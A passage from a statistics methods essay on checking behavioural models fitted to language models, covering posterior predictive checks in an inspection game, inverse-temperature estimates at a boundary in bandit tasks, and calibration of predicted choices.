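But the score measures only how well a model predicts the next choice given the real history up to that point. If the model mispredicts trial 40, it still uses the real outcome of that trial to predict trial 41. In a free-running simulation, the model instead generates every choice and learns from the simulated results, so it can drift far from anything the agent did. A posterior predictive check can use either kind of prediction, so analysts who report a passed check should state which kind they used. Sohail and colleagues used free-running simulation.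 For each group, they drew 2,000 sets of parameters from the winning model's posterior and simulated a full set of games with each.

A rule can predict individual choices well and still simulate very different behavior. DeepSeek changed its choice on only 0.4 percent of trials, so a rule that repeats the previous choice with probability 0.996 predicts it very well. Even if the first choice of each game is a coin flip, the rule's LOOIC would be about 460, far better than the reinforcement learning model's 708 (lower is better). But if the rule generated its own sequence of choices, about half of the simulated agents would start by working and mostly keep working. The agents would work in about 50 percent of trials overall, whereas DeepSeek worked in 1.4 percent.

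### What the simulated games looked like

The check used three statistics: the share of trials on which participants worked, the share on which they switched from their previous choice, and their mean payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. Sohail and colleagues used a region of practical equivalence instead of p-values, treating differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as small enough to ignore. For each of the 2,000 simulations, they subtracted the real group average from the simulated one. They accepted a statistic if more than 97.5 percent of these differences fell within the region, rejected it if fewer than 2.5 percent did, and otherwise left it undecided.

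The table gives the real value first and the simulated average second. A dagger marks the statistics that they did not accept.

| Group | Winning model | Working | Switching | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 0.336 / 0.352 | 0.455 / 0.479 | 0.545 / 0.524 |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 0.014 / 0.662† | 0.004 / 0.066† | 0.359 / 0.542† |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.048 / 0.591† | 0.044 / 0.091† | 0.371 / 0.518† |
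| GPT-5 | Influence play | 0.343 / 0.324 | 0.531 / 0.426† | 0.533 / 0.516 |
| DeepSeek, prediction prompt | Fictitious play | 0.396 / 0.342† | 0.393 / 0.396 | 0.502 / 0.530 |
| Gemini, prediction prompt | Influence play | 0.234 / 0.261 | 0.223 / 0.292† | 0.448 / 0.465 |
| GPT-4.1, prediction prompt | Influence play | 0.466 / 0.436 | 0.696 / 0.687 | 0.556 / 0.521 |

The worst failures were in the two groups whose choices were easiest to predict. DeepSeek worked in 1.4 percent of trials, but agents simulated from its winning model worked in 66 percent. For GPT-4.1 the figures are 4.8 and 59 percent. Sohail and colleagues' plots show the simulated agents' probability of working drifting upward over the game while the real agents' stayed near zero. The payoffs suggest why. Against this employer, the real DeepSeek earned 0.359 by nearly always shirking, while its simulated counterparts earned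 0.542 by working most of the time. A simulated agent that happens to try working gets a better payoff and, because the model learns from payoffs, works more. The real DeepSeek hardly ever tried working, so its history contained almost no payoffs from working, and predicting its next choice from that history never exposed the problem.

The constant-probability baseline lost the comparison for DeepSeek, with a LOOIC of about 907. Its only parameter is the rate of working, so it should simulate a rate close to 1.4 percent. At a constant 1.4 percent, the switching rate would be about 2.8 percent, which is within 5 percentage points of the real 0.4 percent. The baseline would probably have passed the checks on two of the statistics that the winning model failed.

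GPT-5's result is less dramatic but matters more for the study's conclusions. Influence play reproduces GPT-5's rate of working and its payoff, but it simulates switching on 42.6 percent of trials when the real figure is 53.1 percent, or about 63 switches per game instead of 79. Independent choices at GPT-5's rate of working would switch on at most 45 percent of trials, so GPT-5 alternated more than independent draws would, and its fitted model alternated slightly less. Influence play can produce frequent switching, though. For GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt, it simulated switching on 68.7 percent of trials, close to the real 69.6 percent.

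A model can thus win a comparison without fitting the data, because the comparison only ranks the candidates that the analyst included. The same is true of other ranking methods. In a second experiment, on rock-paper-scissors, Sohail and colleagues estimated the probability that each of six models was the most common one among the agents. For GPT-5, the probability for a model called ToMk was 1.00. Before the penalty for extra parameters, a five-parameter model fitted GPT-5's choices about as well as ToMk, which has three parameters (p = 0.48). ToMk's probability could have been 1.00 even if all six models had simulated the game badly.

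Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, make this complaint about statistics in general. They argue that viewing Bayesian inference as updating the probabilities of rival models has led researchers to compare models without checking any of them.

### Using the data twice

The main criticism of posterior predictive checks is that they use the same data to fit the model and to test it. Fitting the model brings its simulations closer to the real data, so the two may agree even if the model is wrong.

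The clearest case is the mean of a normal distribution. Suppose n observations come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known variance σ², and the prior on θ is flat. The posterior for θ is then normal, centered on the sample mean ȳ, with variance σ²/n. For a given θ, the mean of a simulated data set is also normal, with center θ and variance σ²/n. Adding the two sources of variation gives

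ȳ_rep | y ~ Normal(ȳ, 2σ²/n)

The simulated means are centered exactly on the real one, so half of them lie above it, and the p-value is 0.5 whatever the data are. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, extend the example to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the sample mean does not stabilize as the sample grows. A normal model is badly wrong for such data, but the p-value for the mean still converges to 0.5.

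An ordinary p-value is uniformly distributed when the model is correct, so it falls below 0.05 in 5 percent of data sets. Xiao-Li Meng showed in 1994 that posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around 0.5 instead, and that a correct model gets a value below any threshold α at most 2α of the time, averaging over the prior. M. J. Bayarri and James Berger wrote in 2000 that using the data both to fit and to check the model "can induce unnatural behavior". In the same year James Robins, Aad van der Vaart and Valérie Ventura derived the p-value's distribution in large samples. As Moran and colleagues summarize their result, the p-value is uniform if the statistic is independent of the parameter estimates and equals 0.5 if the two are perfectly correlated.

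Most statistics fall between these extremes. Write r for the correlation between the statistic and the estimate of a single parameter. In large samples, the algebra of the normal example then gives the standardized distance between real and simulated statistics a variance of (1 − r²)/(1 + r²) instead of 1. When r² is one half, the variance is one third, and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects a correct model only about 0.2 percent of the time. Such a test is called conservative, and it also misses many wrong models.

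Clustering also occurs in realistic models. In *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (2008), Bayarri and Castellanos simulated 1,000 data sets from a correct model with grouped observations. Posterior predictive p-values still bunched around the middle with 200 groups. Their *Rejoinder* (2008) explains that a wrong model can escape detection because fitting shifts the parameters to compensate for the model's deficiency, so the simulations end up in the wrong place but close to the data.

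Gelman and colleagues show how much this can matter for a global test based on squared residuals. With 250 observations and 200 fitted parameters, the best-fitting version of a linear model should have a sum of squared standardized residuals of about 50. If the sum is 80, the classical test puts it three standard deviations above expectation, but a posterior predictive check that averages over the parameters puts it only one above. They argue that the misfit may not matter for practical purposes, since the data are still close to what the model would generate. This is less reassuring for an analyst who wants to know whether the model is right.

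The clustering also makes a long list of passed checks less impressive. If 60 independent checks each had a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a correct model would pass all of them only about 5 percent of the time. Helzner's 60 checks were not independent, but p-values that cluster around 0.5 by construction also make a perfect record more likely.

Posterior predictive checks aren't always too lenient. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) shows that Meng's bound of 2α is attainable, so in some problems a correct model fails twice as often as the nominal rate. Even so, there is little doubt about the large failures in the inspection game. The simulated switching rates for GPT-5 lie almost entirely between 0.42 and 0.44, far from the observed 0.531, and the p-value would still be tiny if doubled. If using the data twice distorted the results there, it more likely helped the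 models that passed.

### Choosing statistics that the parameters do not fit

One reply is to choose a statistic that the model's parameters don't fit directly. A normal model has a parameter for the mean and will nearly always match it, but it has none for skewness, so checking skewness can reveal a poor fit. In the example of the alternating agent, the single parameter fits the count and cannot affect the order.

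Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, goes further and defends the p-value of 0.5 for the mean. Suppose the prior for θ is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 100, and we have a single observation of 500 with a standard error of 1. The posterior predictive p-value is 0.486. A p-value rescaled to be uniform would be 0.0000003, because 500 is five standard deviations from the prior mean. But the posterior distribution is centered on 499.95, which is an excellent estimate of θ. Gelman therefore considers 0.486 the right result, since the fitted model captures this feature of the data, and attributes the tiny rescaled p-value to a prior that no longer matters.

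Gelman asks whether the fitted model reproduces the mean, and his argument holds for that question. But a match gives no evidence for the rest of the model. In the inspection game, the constant-probability baseline would match almost any rate of working, so the match would show nothing about why an agent works.

The three learning models have no parameter for the rate of working, so matching that rate is a harder test for them, and the reinforcement learning model failed it. Switching depends more on the parameters. Among the 67 people, those with a higher fitted κ switched more and also earned more, as Sohail and colleagues had predicted. Fitting κ therefore partly fits the switching rate, so a match in switching is weaker evidence for a model. GPT-5's mismatch is stronger evidence against one, because it remained even though κ could be adjusted to reduce it.

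Payoff adds less than a third independent test would, because it depends mostly on how often a participant works and how the employer responds. In the table, every group that failed on payoff also failed on working. Sohail and colleagues had a better third statistic, a measure of how closely each participant's choices followed the employer's previous move, but they used it to interpret η and not to check the simulations. Fictitious play and influence play are theories of how an employee responds to the employer, so checking whether simulated agents respond to an inspection as strongly as real participants do would test them more directly.

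The statistics should also be computed only from observed choices. Gelman's second example has 1,000 data points, 990 of them missing. If the analyst fills in the missing points from the model and then computes the skewness of all 1,000, the check can hardly fail, because it mostly compares the model with itself. All three inspection-game statistics use only observed choices. A check on the beliefs that a fitted model attributes to GPT-5 would have the same problem as Gelman's example, because the model supplies those beliefs.

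### Checking as exploration

The second reply is that a check doesn't need a fixed false-alarm rate. Gelman and colleagues speak of "assessment" rather than testing because they think virtually all models are wrong, and the useful question is whether a model fits in the respects that matter for the problem at hand. Gelman makes the same case against Bayarri and Castellanos in *Comment* (2008), where he describes model checking as a way to understand the differences between model and data. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland, whose paper on p-values appeared in the first section, disagrees. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), Gelman attributes the disagreement to whether an analyst's purpose is to reject models at a known rate or to explore how they fail.

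Gelman and Shalizi illustrate exploration with a model of voting in the United States. The model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect on votes in every state. They didn't need a p-value to find that this was wrong, because graphs of the real and predicted votes showed it. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found that the gap between how rich and poor people voted was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

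Similarly, the plot of DeepSeek's simulated games shows an error that grows over the game, which suggests that the learning part of the model needs repair. The cause of GPT-5's extra switches is less clear. They might come from a preference for alternating, from deeper reasoning about the employer, or from the prompt's ten-trial record. To decide among these, the analyst would have to build each one into a larger model and estimate it, or change the prompt.

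Critics have raised other objections to the exploratory view. In a comment published with the 1996 paper, the statistician David Draper asked how small a p-value must be to make a model unacceptable. He argued that a model must be good enough for some purpose, and that a p-value doesn't measure how much being wrong would matter for that purpose. On the philosophical side, *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) lists Denny Borsboom and Brian Haig among the sympathetic critics of Gelman's position, and reports Gelman's own admission that his position is underdeveloped.

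The region of practical equivalence is one answer to Draper, since it sets the acceptable error in advance and in meaningful units. It also gives very different results from a p-value, because the simulated averages come from thousands of choices and vary little. The middle 95 percent of them often spans only 0.01 or 0.02. People switched on 45.5 percent of trials, but nearly all simulations lie between 47 and 49 percent. Sohail and colleagues accepted this statistic, although its p-value would be close to 1. Nine of the 12 statistics they accepted lie clearly outside the central 95 percent of the simulations. Someone who wanted to reject every false model could therefore reject influence play even for people. With this much data, the result depends on how large an error the analyst will accept, and the dispute over conservative p-values hardly affects it.

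A tolerance of 0.05 is not equally strict for all three statistics. For a participant who switches on 0.4 percent of trials, it would accept a model that switches on 5 percent, more than ten times as often. For payoffs, it is too loose to separate most of the groups. A model that simulated a payoff of 0.51 for every group would be within the tolerance for people, for GPT-5, and for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt.

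Draper's question about purpose matters most for GPT-5. Anyone who wants to forecast its earnings in this game can use the fitted influence-play model. Sohail and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that GPT-5 reasons about the employer's beliefs without being prompted to. Their evidence is the second-order term κ, which among people is most strongly associated with switching, the one statistic the model gets wrong for GPT-5. They acknowledge that uneven simulation accuracy limits what the fitted models can show about underlying reasoning. The good LOOIC score is still evidence that GPT-5 responds to the game's history in some systematic way, since influence play beat the constant-probability baseline by a wide margin.

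### Holding data out

The third reply is to stop using the data twice. Moran and colleagues divide the data into two parts, y_obs and y_new, fit the model to the first part and check its simulations against the second:

p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y_new) | y_obs, y_new)

In the normal example with two parts of n observations each, the simulations are still centered on the mean of the fitted part, but the check now compares them with the mean of the other part. When the model is right, the difference between the two means has variance 2σ²/n, the same as the simulations, so the p-value is uniform. When the data come from a Cauchy distribution, the two means differ greatly, and with enough data the check is almost certain to reject the model. In a regression with 100 coefficients fitted to 50 observations, when a loose prior let the regression follow the noise, the ordinary check gave p-values near 0.5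 and the held-out check gave p-values near 0.

Rescaling the ordinary p-value is not a substitute. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) describes simulating many data sets from the prior and the model, computing the posterior predictive p-value of each, and ranking the real p-value among them. The result is uniform when the prior and the model are right. But Moran and colleagues prove that for the mean of a normal model it is also uniform when the data are Cauchy. Rescaling cannot separate the two cases because the original p-value does not distinguish them.

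Splitting leaves less data in each part, which *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) warns may reduce the power to detect a wrong model. The result also depends on how the analyst divides the data. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) addresses both problems with a "divided" check, which splits the data in several ways and combines the p-values. Statisticians still disagree about whether splitting is worth the trouble, but *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) takes it as settled that the ordinary check is uncalibrated and that the held-out check is calibrated under standard conditions.

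Splitting the data does not fix a poorly chosen statistic. If the alternating agent makes 40 choices, each half contains 10 A's and 10 B's, so a model fitted to one half exactly predicts the count in the other.

The inspection game also shows that holding data out is not enough if the check tests only predictions of the next choice. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates how well a model predicts choices it was not fitted to, so the comparison that favored reinforcement learning for DeepSeek already avoided the double use of data. It did not reveal the failure because every prediction started from the real history. Simulating the whole game exposed the failure, even though the simulation used the same data as the fit.

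An analyst who wanted both protections would hold out whole games, for example by fitting influence play to 50 of GPT-5's games and simulating the other 50. Sohail and colleagues found that agents running the same language model under the same prompt were nearly identical, with almost no variation in their fitted parameters, so the held-out games would closely resemble the fitted ones. The switching rate would probably still fail the check, and the accepted statistics would probably still pass.

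A held-out check on a language model is therefore more demanding when the held-out games differ from the fitted ones in some relevant way. The employer program in this experiment always used the same settings. If GPT-5 anticipates how an employer will react, parameters fitted to its play against one employer should also predict its play against another that learns faster or ignores the employee.

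## Two-armed bandits: when a noise parameter sits at its limit

In the inspection game, the misfit became visible only when Sohail and colleagues simulated new games. Sometimes the fitted parameters already show signs of a problem, because an estimate is at the edge of the range the analyst allowed. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports such an estimate for the inverse temperature in a learning model fitted to language models playing a two-armed bandit. In this game, a player chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of a reward.

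### Stuck on one planet

The prompt described a space explorer who visits Planet X or Planet Y to find gold coins. It listed the result of every earlier trip, and the model replied with one letter. In the equal condition, each planet gave coins 25 percent of the time. In the unequal condition, X gave coins 75 percent of the time and Y 25 percent. Wang and colleagues tested versions of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 at four settings of temperature and top-p, which restricts the random draw to the most likely tokens. Each combination of model, setting and condition had 200 runs of 100 trials.

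At the strictest setting (sampling temperature 0, top-p 0.5), the systems earned 24.6 to 25.4 payoffs per run in the equal condition. Any strategy would earn about that much, so the totals don't show how the systems chose. In 90 to 97 percent of runs, at least 80 percent of choices went to a single planet. DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after only 3 percent of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9 percent. The first choice was almost always X, but some runs later settled on Y. At one of the other settings, DeepSeek's choices averaged 50 percent for each planet across all runs.

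### The learning model and its estimates

Wang and colleagues explained these choices with the Rescorla-Wagner model, which gives each planet a value V and updates the chosen planet's value after every trial:

new V = V + A(r − V)

Here r is the reward and A is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Both values start at 0. If A is 0.2 and a planet's value is 0.25, a payoff of 1 raises the value to 0.40 and a payoff of 0 lowers it to 0.20. The other planet's value stays the same. The softmax choice rule turns the gap between the two values into choice probabilities.

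Each run had its own A and β, drawn from a group-level distribution. The fit restricted β to the range 0 to 5 to keep it interpretable.

The group learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 in the equal condition and between 0.17 and 0.33 in the unequal one. The group estimates of β in the equal condition were all between 4.998 and 4.999. The prior on the group value was uniform from 0 to 5, so the prior probability of a value above 4.998 was 1 in 2,500. Most estimates of β in the unequal condition were also above 4.99.

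Wang and colleagues write in their results that the estimates reflect "genuine over-determinism in policy rather than a boundary-induced distortion". They are less sure in their closing section, where they suggest that adding a term for repetition, or one for lapses and badly formatted answers, could show whether the estimates sit at the ceiling because of determinism or because the model is misspecified.

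GPT-4.1 switched after losses three times as often as DeepSeek, yet their β estimates are practically the same. The fitted values would probably have been higher without the upper limit, and the limit erased any differences in β. The similar estimates therefore don't show that the data determine β precisely. The reliability of β across runs was also about zero in the equal condition, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the limit.

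### What an inverse temperature of 5 allows

The following calculation is not in their paper. It uses only the published estimates and assumes that they coded a payoff as 1 and a loss as 0.

Suppose a system settles on X in the equal condition and never tries Y. The value of X then averages at most 0.25, and the value of Y stays at 0. With a gap of 0.25 and β = 5, the model gives another choice of X a probability of

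1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.25)) = 0.78

Fluctuations in the value of X cannot raise the average probability of choosing it above 78 percent, because the curve flattens as the gap grows, so upward swings add less than downward swings take away. Right after a loss the value is lower, and with the fitted learning rates the model predicts a switch 24 to 27 percent of the time, but the real systems switched 3 to 9 percent of the time. The model also gives 50 consecutive choices of X a probability of about 3 in a million, but about two thirds of DeepSeek's and Gemini's runs never left one planet after a warm-up period. With a gap of 0.25, β would have to be between about 9 and 14 to match the observed switching rates.

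In the unequal condition, the gap can reach 0.75, where the predicted probability of staying is 98 percent. Immediately after a loss, it is 92 to 96 percent. At the strictest setting, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed after 98 to 99 percent of losses and GPT-4.1 after 90 percent, so the limit worsens the fit much less here. The model also fits reasonably well in the one case where β was clearly below the limit, Gemini at sampling temperature 2, with a β of 0.93. With values of 0.75 and 0.25, that β predicts choosing the better planet 61 percent of the time, and Gemini chose it 65 percent of the time.

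A short simulation can check the calculation. It sets β to 5 and A to 0.15, and starts both values at 0. On each of 100 trials, it draws a choice from the softmax rule, rewards the chosen planet with probability 0.25, and updates that planet's value. It repeats this for 200 runs and counts how often the simulated explorer switches after a loss. The explorer should switch even more often than the formula suggests, because it will try both planets, both values will move toward 0.25, and the gap between them will shrink. Wang and colleagues generated choices from their fitted model for a posterior predictive check, but they do not report how these compared with the real choices.

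The calculation holds only if rewards were coded as 1 and 0. The paper's totals of about 25 per 100 trials and its reward of 0 for invalid answers support this coding. However, the same learning model in the standard package hBayesDM, *bandit2arm delta* (2022), which also limits β to 5 by default, expects losses coded as −1. With that coding, the value of X would average −0.5 and an untried Y would look better, so a system that stayed on X would push the estimate of β toward 0. If the fit instead used a reward of 100 for the 100 coins in the prompt, a switching rate of 3 percent would imply a β of about 0.14. Neither alternative would easily produce estimates near 5, so estimates near the ceiling also favor 1 and 0.

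### Determinism, habit or deafness to losses

An estimate at a limit is not always wrong, because a system that always picks the option it values more has an infinite β, and its estimate will hit any limit. The next step is to raise the limit and fit again. If β settles at, say, 14 and the simulated runs now switch as rarely as the real ones, the limit was the main problem. If the simulated runs still don't match the real ones, the model lacks something.

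One candidate is a habit of repeating the last choice, like the choice kernel that Wilson and Collins describe. Add a constant κ to the log-odds of staying, so that

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β × gap + κ)))

where the gap is the value of the current planet minus that of the other. With a gap of 0.25, a system with β = 14 and no habit stays 97 percent of the time. So does a system with β = 2 and κ = 3, because both have log-odds of 3.5. A fit without κ can match the second system only by raising β, which turns a habit into apparent determinism.

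Unequal learning is another candidate. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* explains that people who learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones also repeat their choices. In the planet game, a system that ignored losses would raise the value of its planet toward 1 with every payoff. Once that value was close to 1, the system would stay 99 percent of the time even with β = 5.

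All these errors show up in the residuals. For a run spent entirely on X, a model with β capped at 5 gives residuals that all have the same sign. The lag-1 statistic from the matching-pennies section averages at least 2.8 over 100 such trials, which is significant. A fixed preference for X would produce the same streaks, though it could not explain the runs that settled on Y. Refitting with a higher limit on β is more informative, because the streaks should mostly disappear if the system simply follows its values closely, whereas a habit should make them persist on trials where the other planet has recently given higher rewards.

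### How other terms change the noise estimate

A later experiment by the same researchers shows how strongly β depends on the rest of the fitted model. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) changed the planets' payoff probabilities during the game without announcing when, following either a fixed cycle or a random order. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each played 200 games of 250 trials under each schedule. A fitted model with separate learning rates for wins and losses gave estimates of β from 3.3 to 8.5. This study coded losses as −1 instead of 0, which doubles the gaps between values, so these estimates correspond to about 7 to 17 on the 0 and 1 scale and would all have exceeded the earlier study's limit of 5.

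Wang and colleagues then let the value of the unchosen planet move in the opposite direction, so that a payoff from one planet also made the other look worse. The estimate of β fell for every language model under both schedules. DeepSeek's fell from 3.3 to 2.5 under the fixed schedule and from 7.5 to 2.5 under the random one. With the simpler model, DeepSeek therefore appears far more deterministic under the random schedule, but with the larger model the difference almost disappears. DeepSeek switched after about 4 percent of losses under both schedules. Wang and colleagues conclude that the inverse temperature "can become a catch-all for missing structure," such as repetition unrelated to value.

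A missing term can also lower β. In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted softmax models to two slot-machine games. One had two machines with fixed average payoffs and lasted 10 rounds, and the other had four machines with drifting payoffs and lasted 300. The simplest model used only the machines' estimated values. The largest added bonuses for choosing machines with uncertain payoffs and for repeating the last choice. The table shows the estimates of β, which are small because the payoffs are in points and often differ by ten or more.

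| System | Game | Values only | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Two machines | 0.241 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Four machines | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | Two machines | 0.247 | 0.416 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | Four machines | 0.243 | 0.103 |

When the fitted model includes only values, DeepSeek-R1 looks about equally noisy in the two games. When it also includes both bonuses, DeepSeek-R1's β is more than four times as high in the two-machine game. Adding the bonuses also predicts held-out choices in that game much better, raising their geometric mean probability from 70 to 82 percent. Some of the apparent noise was a preference for trying uncertain machines.

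### Fitting the wrong model to known algorithms

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters for a language model. Zhang and colleagues therefore also fitted their largest model to choices from three standard algorithms with known rules. None of the algorithms follows the softmax model, so the fits show what estimates the model produces when it is wrong.

The ε-greedy algorithm picks the machine with the best average payoff so far, except that with probability ε it picks at random. In a 300-round version of the two-machine game, the estimate of β fell steadily as ε rose, from 0.70 when ε was 0 to 0.11 at 0.1 and 0.01 at 0.9. β worked well as a measure of relative randomness, but the other parameters were less trustworthy. The algorithm doesn't use its previous choice, but at ε = 0 its fitted repetition bonus was 12.5 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that such algorithms keep choosing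 the same machine until new results change their estimates. The algorithm doesn't use uncertainty either, yet the fitted uncertainty bonus was −4.5 at ε = 0.1 and 27 at ε = 0.9, both many standard deviations from zero.

The Upper Confidence Bound algorithm is a harder case for the model, because it is designed to favor machines it has tried less often. Its fitted uncertainty bonus was 1.4 in the two-machine game, which is correctly positive, but −10 in the four-machine game. Every language model also had a negative bonus in the four-machine game, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that these systems do not explore effectively. That may be true of their performance, but a negative bonus does not show that the systems ignore or avoid uncertainty, since an algorithm built to seek uncertainty also gets one.

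Zhang and colleagues call their approach a "projection framework", meaning that the parameters describe the closest match within the model, not necessarily how the agent works. This is reasonable for comparisons such as which agent chooses more randomly, but it does not support reading a repetition bonus as a habit. Adding such a term to the planet model would therefore not be enough to show that the agent has a habit.

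### Why better prediction does not settle it

Comparing predictions does not settle it either. In the inspection game, a rule that repeats the last choice would have predicted DeepSeek very well, and *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that such a model also did reasonably well in a reversal-learning task. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (Xie, 2026) used simulated players whose rule was known to test how much a model that predicts well can differ from the process that produced the choices. In one version of a game with four options whose payoffs drifted, the players followed their learned values on 90 percent of trials and chose at random on the rest, with no built-in tendency to repeat their last choice.

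Xie trained several predictors on these players' choices, including a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and a simple Rescorla-Wagner model with a softmax rule. Llama gave the real choices a geometric mean probability of 68 percent, against 57 percent for the simple model. Llama reached 62 percent even when trained without any rewards. Xie then replaced each player's recorded rewards with another player's and kept the choices unchanged. Under the players' true rule, the probability of those choices fell from 70 to 9 percent, while Llama's fell only from 68 to 56 percent. The simple model's probabilities changed more like the true rule's, although it predicted the choices less well than Llama.

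This ranking did not hold in a second game, played on a grid, where Llama predicted better and responded more faithfully than the simple model. Xie therefore argues only that analysts must test prediction and response separately, not that simple models are better in general. A repetition term can improve predictions even when players have no habit of repeating choices, because their earlier choices reflect the rewards that guided them.

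Because a language model's prompt contains the whole history, the analyst can change the rewards and test the model directly. In the planet game, the analyst could edit the record so that X, the planet just visited, has a value of 0 and Y has a value of 0.25. The system with β = 14 and no habit would then stay on X only 3 percent of the time, while the system with β = 2 and κ = 3 would stay 92 percent of the time. The two behave identically when the gap favors X. To check whether a system ignores losses, the analyst could give X several early payoffs followed by a long losing streak. Ordinary learning would lower X's value again, but a system that ignored losses would value X as highly as before the streak.

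## One inferred belief behind sixteen prompts: calibration of predicted choices

In the inspection and planet games, each choice depended on what had happened earlier. Smolin and Wilder instead tested whether one number, read as a degree of belief, predicts how a language model answers many separate questions about a single uncertain fact. Such predictions can rank the answers correctly from less to more likely and still get the probabilities wrong. Checking the probabilities requires different tools from a runs test or a simulated game.

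### Sixteen answers about each case

The experiment covered three domains with 500 cases each. In the medical domain, each case was a patient from a US health survey, and the uncertain fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, each case was the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the uncertain fact was whether a given player was one. In the third, the language model read about two conditions of a social science survey experiment and had to judge whether Condition A had produced the higher average response.

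Nine language models answered 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts asked how likely the fact was, as a number, on a five-point verbal scale, or as one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 used three framings at four settings each. At one setting, for example, the first framing told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20 percent. The second offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. The third described a missed case as 4 times as bad as a needless screening. An agent that maximizes expected payoff would decide the same way in all three framings, because the bet breaks even at a probability of 0.2 (0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0).

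The fitted model gives each case a belief z between 0 and 1, and gives each decision prompt j its own choice curve:

logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j × logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Smolin and Wilder required β_j to be positive, so that a stronger belief never makes a yes less likely. The probability of a yes is one half where logit(z) = −α_j/β_j, and they call this value of z the decision threshold. For a prompt with β = 3 and a threshold of 0.20, the probability of a yes is 8 percent at z = 0.10 and 83 percent at z = 0.30. As with the inverse temperature, a larger β_j brings the choices closer to a strict cutoff. The numerical reports fix the scale of z under the model's assumption that their average is z.

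Smolin and Wilder estimated the curves from about 64 percent of the cases, used 16 percent to decide when to stop fitting, and kept the rest, about 100 per language model and domain, for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers.

Calibration here concerns the analyst's predictions about the system, not the system's beliefs about the world. A language model could badly misjudge who has kidney disease, and the analyst's predicted probabilities for its decisions could still be well calibrated. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, noting that a decision maker may hold inaccurate beliefs in good faith.

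### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

The main measure was the concordance index. Among all pairs of cases with different answers, it is the fraction in which the case with the higher answer also got the higher prediction, with tied predictions counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The most capable language models scored 0.8 to 0.95 across the three domains, and the less capable ones scored much lower.

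Concordance measures discrimination, which is how well predictions rank likely choices above unlikely ones. Suppose a system says yes to 90 of 100 prompts phrased as rules and 10 of 100 phrased as bets. The table compares three models for predicting these answers. Its last column gives the expected calibration error, which here is the average gap between the predicted and observed shares of yes answers.

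| Analyst's model | Predicted yes, rules | Predicted yes, bets | Concordance | R² | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Too cautious | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The 100 yes answers and 100 no answers form 10,000 pairs. Both the correct model and the cautious one rank 8,100 pairs correctly, rank 100 wrongly and tie on 1,800, which gives a concordance of 0.90. The cautious model's probabilities are wrong by 35 percentage points, but concordance depends only on the order of the predictions. The constant model is perfectly calibrated, since half of all answers are yes, but it gives both kinds of prompt the same probability.

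*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the ADNEX model, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. In a test on 894 women, its concordance was 0.91, but 23 percent more tumors were malignant than it predicted. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would not change its concordance, but a doctor following the model would then advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

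Smolin and Wilder also report R², the share of the variation in answers that the predictions account for, which was 60 to 90 percent for the most capable language models. Unlike concordance, R² falls when the predicted probabilities are wrong, because it depends on the squared difference between prediction and answer. The expected squared error is the unavoidable variance of the choices plus the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities. For the cautious model, this is 0.09 + 0.35² = 0.2125.

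R² therefore limits how miscalibrated the predictions can be. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.25, so an R² of 0.90 means a mean squared error of at most 0.025. Even if all of that error were miscalibration, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between predicted and true probabilities would be at most 0.16. At an R² of 0.60, the gap could be as large as 0.32.

### The reliability diagram and its summary number

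The most direct check of calibration is a reliability diagram, which groups predictions by their probability and plots the average prediction in each group against the observed share of yes answers. If the predictions are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. For ADNEX, the curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated risk across nearly its whole range.

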